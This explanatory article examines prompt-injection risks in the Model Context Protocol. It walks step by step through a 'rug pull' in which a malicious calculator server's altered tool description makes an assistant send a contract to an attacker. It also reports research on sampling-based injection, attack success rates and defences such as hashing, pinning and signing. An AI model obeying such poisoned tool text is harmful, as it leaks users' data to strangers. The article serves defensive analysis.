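Suppose a user connects an assistant to their company's mail server, which has a tool called `send_email`, and to a stranger's calculator server.

1. The calculator's description is harmless at first, and the user approves both servers.
2. A week later, the stranger adds a false technical note to the description. According to the note, `send_email` works only if every message goes to a certain address, which belongs to the stranger.
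3. The client fetches the calculator's tool list again, and the host gives the new description to the model along with the mail server's.
4. The user asks the assistant to email a contract to a colleague. The model calls `send_email` with the stranger's address.
5. The mail server finds a valid token and sends the contract to the stranger.

Invariant Labs calls the change in step 2 a "rug pull" and the calculator's influence over the mail tool "shadowing". The researchers demonstrated the email redirection in Cursor, using a tool description that was malicious from the start. The agent sent emails to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient, and the change of recipient appeared only in the tool call's arguments.

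This attack doesn't break any of MCP's login rules. The mail server's token has the right audience, and the user approved it on a genuine login page. The log doesn't list the calculator as a tool the model used. The attack also wouldn't trigger a prompt about a changed launch command, like Cursor's.

At step 3, the client could stop the attack by comparing the new description with the one the user approved. At step 4, the host could stop it by showing the full recipient address and waiting for the user to confirm, though a busy user might not read the address.

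### What the rules require

The tools page in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol covers both points, but mostly with recommendations. The table also includes two principles from a June 2026 draft of the specification's overview.

| Rule | Applies to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A person can refuse a tool call | Applications | SHOULD |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and show a tool's inputs before the call | Clients | SHOULD |
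| Obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool | Hosts | "must", in lowercase |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Clients | MUST |
| Treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Not stated | "should", in lowercase |
| Notify subscribed clients when the tool list changes | Servers that offer such notices | SHOULD |
| Sanitize tool outputs | Servers | MUST |
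| Validate tool results before the model reads them | Clients | SHOULD |

The strictest rule for clients doesn't cover the attack that Invariant demonstrated, because the rule applies to a tool's annotations and Invariant put the instructions in the tool's description, a separate part of its definition. The broader principle covers descriptions, but its lowercase "should" has no formal force.

It is also hard to know how a client should handle an untrusted description. The model needs the description to decide when to use the tool, so the client can't withhold it and can only limit what the model does afterwards.

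The rule that servers must sanitize their output has a similar weakness. A malicious server has no reason to follow it. An honest calendar server can remove characters that would break a web page, but it can't reliably tell an invitation containing an attacker's instructions from an ordinary one.

The notice of a changed list was not designed to stop a rug pull. A hostile server can simply not send it, and the notice doesn't specify what changed. A client that fetches the list again after its recommended storage time (five minutes in the specification's example) may pick up a new description without a notice. The specification doesn't require the client to ask the user again.

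A tool definition also has no signature, hash or version number. A client can save a copy of a definition and compare later versions with it, but this shows only that the definition changed, not who changed it. Names don't identify the source either, because two servers can each have a tool called `search` and can also share a server name. Clients SHOULD therefore use their own identifiers to tell servers apart.

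These rules have no known link to Invariant's report. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol keeps the same recommendation that a person be able to refuse a call. The revision of 26 March 2025, six days before the report came out, already included annotations.

### Annotations are only hints

Annotations let a server describe a tool's behavior with four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside sources. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive and open to outside content.

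Clients mostly use tool annotations to decide when to ask the user for approval. A client might let a trusted server's read-only tool run without a prompt and ask before a tool deletes files. But a hostile server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

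In their March 2026 post, they defend this compromise and acknowledge its limits. Annotations don't make a model resist prompt injection, and they can't guarantee that a tool won't leak data. Developers who need that guarantee should use a sandbox or network controls. According to the post, a tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the same session. An email search tool is fairly safe alone, but much less so alongside a tool that reads strangers' web pages and another that can send data out.

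That combination prompted some of the proposed new annotations. A hint that a tool returns untrusted content could help a client decide to treat the whole session as contaminated once the model has used that tool. The client could then ask for approval before any tool sends data elsewhere. In the calendar attack, this could stop the theft even after the model had acted on the attacker's text. It wouldn't necessarily stop the redirected email, because a malicious calculator tool can omit the hint or provide a false one.

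The post lists five proposals for new annotations or similar features. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them, SEP-1913, which covers trust and sensitivity. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed four draft proposals under discussion. The Model Context Protocol index from November does not list any proposal from either list as accepted or final.

According to the maintainers, many servers also omit the existing hints, and no client lets users filter tools by them. The closest feature in wide use is the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users turn on.

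The March post cites public research on prompt injection as part of the background to the new proposals. That research has therefore influenced the discussion but hasn't yet led to a new rule.

### Pinning and signing a definition

Invariant's remedy for rug pulls was pinning, in which the client stores a hash of the approved tool definition and asks for approval again if the definition changes. Ten days after its report, the company released a scanner that looks for poisoned and changed tools (Invariant Labs, *Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Microsoft's draft *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) also uses hashes of a tool's description and schema to detect changes. Neither the scanner nor the gateway requires a change to MCP.

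To detect changes to a tool, the client has to hash the right data. In one developer's test, published on Glama, a hash of what the approval dialog had shown detected only one of eight changes, while a hash of the complete definition detected seven. No hash detected the eighth, presumably because the tool's behaviour changed while its definition stayed the same. The developer also made 120 calls to models from two companies, and most of the changes that a description-only hash missed had no effect on either model. Although the test was small, hashing the complete definition seems worthwhile because it adds almost no overhead.

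Several proposals would go further and add protections to the protocol or around it.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1766 | A hash for every tool, published by the server | Open on 1 May 2026 |
| SEP-1763 | A standard way for other software to inspect, alter or block MCP messages | Open on 1 May 2026 |
| SEP-2809 | A check that a server is approved before the host uses it | Draft in June 2026 |
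| MCPS | Signed messages and tool definitions | Internet-Draft, revised in August 2026 |
| ETDI | Verified tool definitions, with new consent when they change | Outside proposal with trial code |

The status of the first two proposals comes from MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). MCP Hangar makes software for controlling MCP traffic and decided to implement both before the maintainers had ruled on them. SEP-2809 is based on *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026). Metere's company wanted its agent to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers safely. Sharif submitted *MCPS* (2026) to the IETF in March as an individual, and its second version expires on 22 February 2027 unless he renews it. ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface.

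On its own, a hash published by the server, as in SEP-1766, does little to protect against a hostile server. The calculator's owner can publish a new hash with the new description, and the hash will match the description. To detect the change, a client has to compare the new hash with the one the user approved, which it can already do by calculating the hashes itself. A standard would still be useful because every client would calculate hashes in the same way, so a company could share one list of approved tools. MCP Hangar requires an administrator to approve each hash, and rejected automatic approval of the first one as a security risk.

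A signature protects against a different attacker, one who breaks into the machine that runs a legitimate calculator tool but doesn't have the publisher's signing key. This attacker can't produce a valid signature for a new description. The signature doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker or if the attacker has also stolen the key.

The maintainers recognize that tools changing after approval is a problem. In June 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed these changes, tool identity across servers, and the integrity of the packages people install as open subjects, with nobody assigned to lead the work on any of them. A November copy of the charter still includes tools that change after approval in the security group's scope. By then the group was meeting monthly instead of every two weeks.

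### The deprecation of sampling

The maintainers left tool definitions largely unchanged but restricted other ways for a server to influence a model. One of these is sampling, in which a server requests generated text from the host's model. For example, a server that summarizes documents can use the user's model, so its operator doesn't have to pay for one.

Sampling also gives a hostile server a direct way to send the model a prompt. In their January 2026 security analysis, *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot showed how a server could label its text as coming from the user. None of the three host applications they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) marked such text as the server's. In their tests, 67.2% of attacks through sampling succeeded.

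The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling through SEP-2577, dated 14 April in the index. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* gives three reasons: few clients supported sampling, it was difficult to implement correctly, and servers could contact a model provider directly. The January analysis came earlier and could have prompted the change, but the proposal does not list it as a reason. The proposal also deprecates roots and logging, which were little used, on similar grounds.

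A later part of the proposal describes the deprecation as having "a net positive effect on security" and names prompt injection and data theft as risks of sampling. But every SEP has to address security, so this doesn't show that security was a motive. The proposal has no known link to the January analysis or any other disclosure.

Sampling still works, but a revision could remove it as early as 28 July 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of deprecated features. The same date applies to dynamic client registration.

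Sampling also comes under the July rule that a server may ask a client questions only while processing that client's request. The rule came from SEP-2260, Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request*, which lists simpler transports as the first reason, a clearer experience for users as the second and a smaller "security surface" as the third. A client that knows which request led to a question can better judge whether to answer it. The maintainers rejected a milder SHOULD NOT because it would have prevented them from simplifying the transports.

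The change probably had little effect on security. A search of GitHub found only one program that broke the new rule, a contrived example by the proposal's author. A hostile server can still make its request during an ordinary tool call. The proposal doesn't cite a disclosure, so there is no known link to one.

### Whether the gap is in the protocol

Maloyan and Namiot argue that MCP itself is flawed and that better implementations alone can't fix it. They identify three gaps: servers don't have to prove what they are entitled to do, hosts can't distinguish a server's prompts from the user's, and text from one server can affect how another is used.

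Researchers ran 847 attack scenarios with three models to compare MCP with direct connections to the same tools. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of cases with MCP and 26.4% without it. When the attack had to spread from one server to another, the rates were 61.3% with MCP and 19.7% without it. The success rate also rose with the number of connected servers. With one hostile server among five, 78.3% of attacks succeeded.

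These rates may not apply to current models, because the models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) all date from 2024. It is also surprising that MCP would double the success rate when the tools and the hostile text were the same. Part of the difference may come from how the test software presented the text to the model, which MCP doesn't determine. The analysis also refers to a version 1.0 of the protocol, which doesn't exist, and wrongly says that servers declare sampling as a capability, when clients offer that feature to servers.

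Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, would give servers certificates, authenticate each message, label prompts with their origin, and ask the user before data moves between servers. In their tests it reduced the overall success rate to 12.4%. Their separate results on isolation show why MCP's designers might hesitate to adopt the strictest version:

| Movement of data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
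|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Elsewhere, Maloyan and Namiot credit AttestMCP with the 8.7% rate, but AttestMCP asks the user by default, which corresponds to the 31.7% rate. Forbidding all movement of data between servers would also stop legitimate work, such as using a setting from a file on one server to query a database on another.

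Others also want changes to the protocol. Invariant Labs called for fixes in the protocol as well as in servers and clients. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists missing integrity and verification controls as a separate class of threat. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency wants developers to rework the whole system, starting with the design of the protocol and the agents, and warns against treating the risks as isolated problems that can be patched at individual endpoints.

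The opposing argument is that the problem starts with the model. Willison, who writes about AI security, wrote in April 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". A signed message can still contain such text. The maintainers similarly argue that a single hostile instruction can make an agent with unrestricted power to run commands leak data, whether it got that power through MCP or from the application itself. In their view, what MCP adds is an easy way for users to combine tools from different servers.

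Both sides are right about different attacks. A protocol could do much more about silent changes to tool definitions. It could require clients to compare each definition with the approved one and ask the user to approve it again if they differ, which would interrupt the attack on the user's email at step 3. This check needs no advance in AI. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* is also right that MCP offers no way to check whether a description is what its publisher wrote. The main drawback of requiring reapproval would be more prompts for users, since honest developers also change their descriptions.

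A protocol could also make impersonation harder by requiring servers to prove who publishes them. That matters because people often install servers without checking their source. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of 127 installation guides instructed users to run code directly from GitHub without verifying it. But proof of identity would not protect a user who chose a malicious publisher, or one whose name was deceptively similar to a trusted publisher's.

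Signatures and hashes wouldn't have stopped the calendar attack, because the calendar server is genuine, its tool definition hasn't changed, and it is supposed to return the event. They also wouldn't stop a poisoned tool whose description is already hostile when the user first approves it. A protocol can label text as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in that text. The application then has to limit what the model can do, for instance by blocking outgoing messages after the model has read a stranger's text.

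Maloyan and Namiot's results support this division. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%. Forbidding the transfers worked much better because it didn't depend on the model's judgement.

### What the maintainers plan next

Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap post lists five priorities: messaging for long-running agents, a single transport, agent identity and company security, better tools and results, and easier SDKs. None includes signed or pinned tool definitions. The identity work covers how agents prove who they are to servers, but defending against the calculator attack calls for checking the server.

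Two planned features could affect the problem indirectly. The roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated on 16 November includes support for ETags, short version labels that web servers use for caching. ETags would help a client notice when an honest server's results change, but they would be weak protection against a hostile server, which could presumably change the content and keep the old label.

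The other feature, progressive discovery, would let a server reveal its tools gradually instead of listing them all at the start. The model would not have to read a hundred descriptions before the user has asked anything. It could also make approval harder, because the user might approve a server before its most dangerous tools have appeared. A client would then have to check each new tool as it arrived.

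Proposals outside the five priorities can still be accepted, but the maintainers warn that they will wait longer and be held to a higher standard. Older proposals also need the support of a working group or the Core Maintainers before their next formal review. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals must be final by about mid-January to be included. SEP-1766 and SEP-2809 have not been accepted yet, so they would have to be both accepted and finalized by then.
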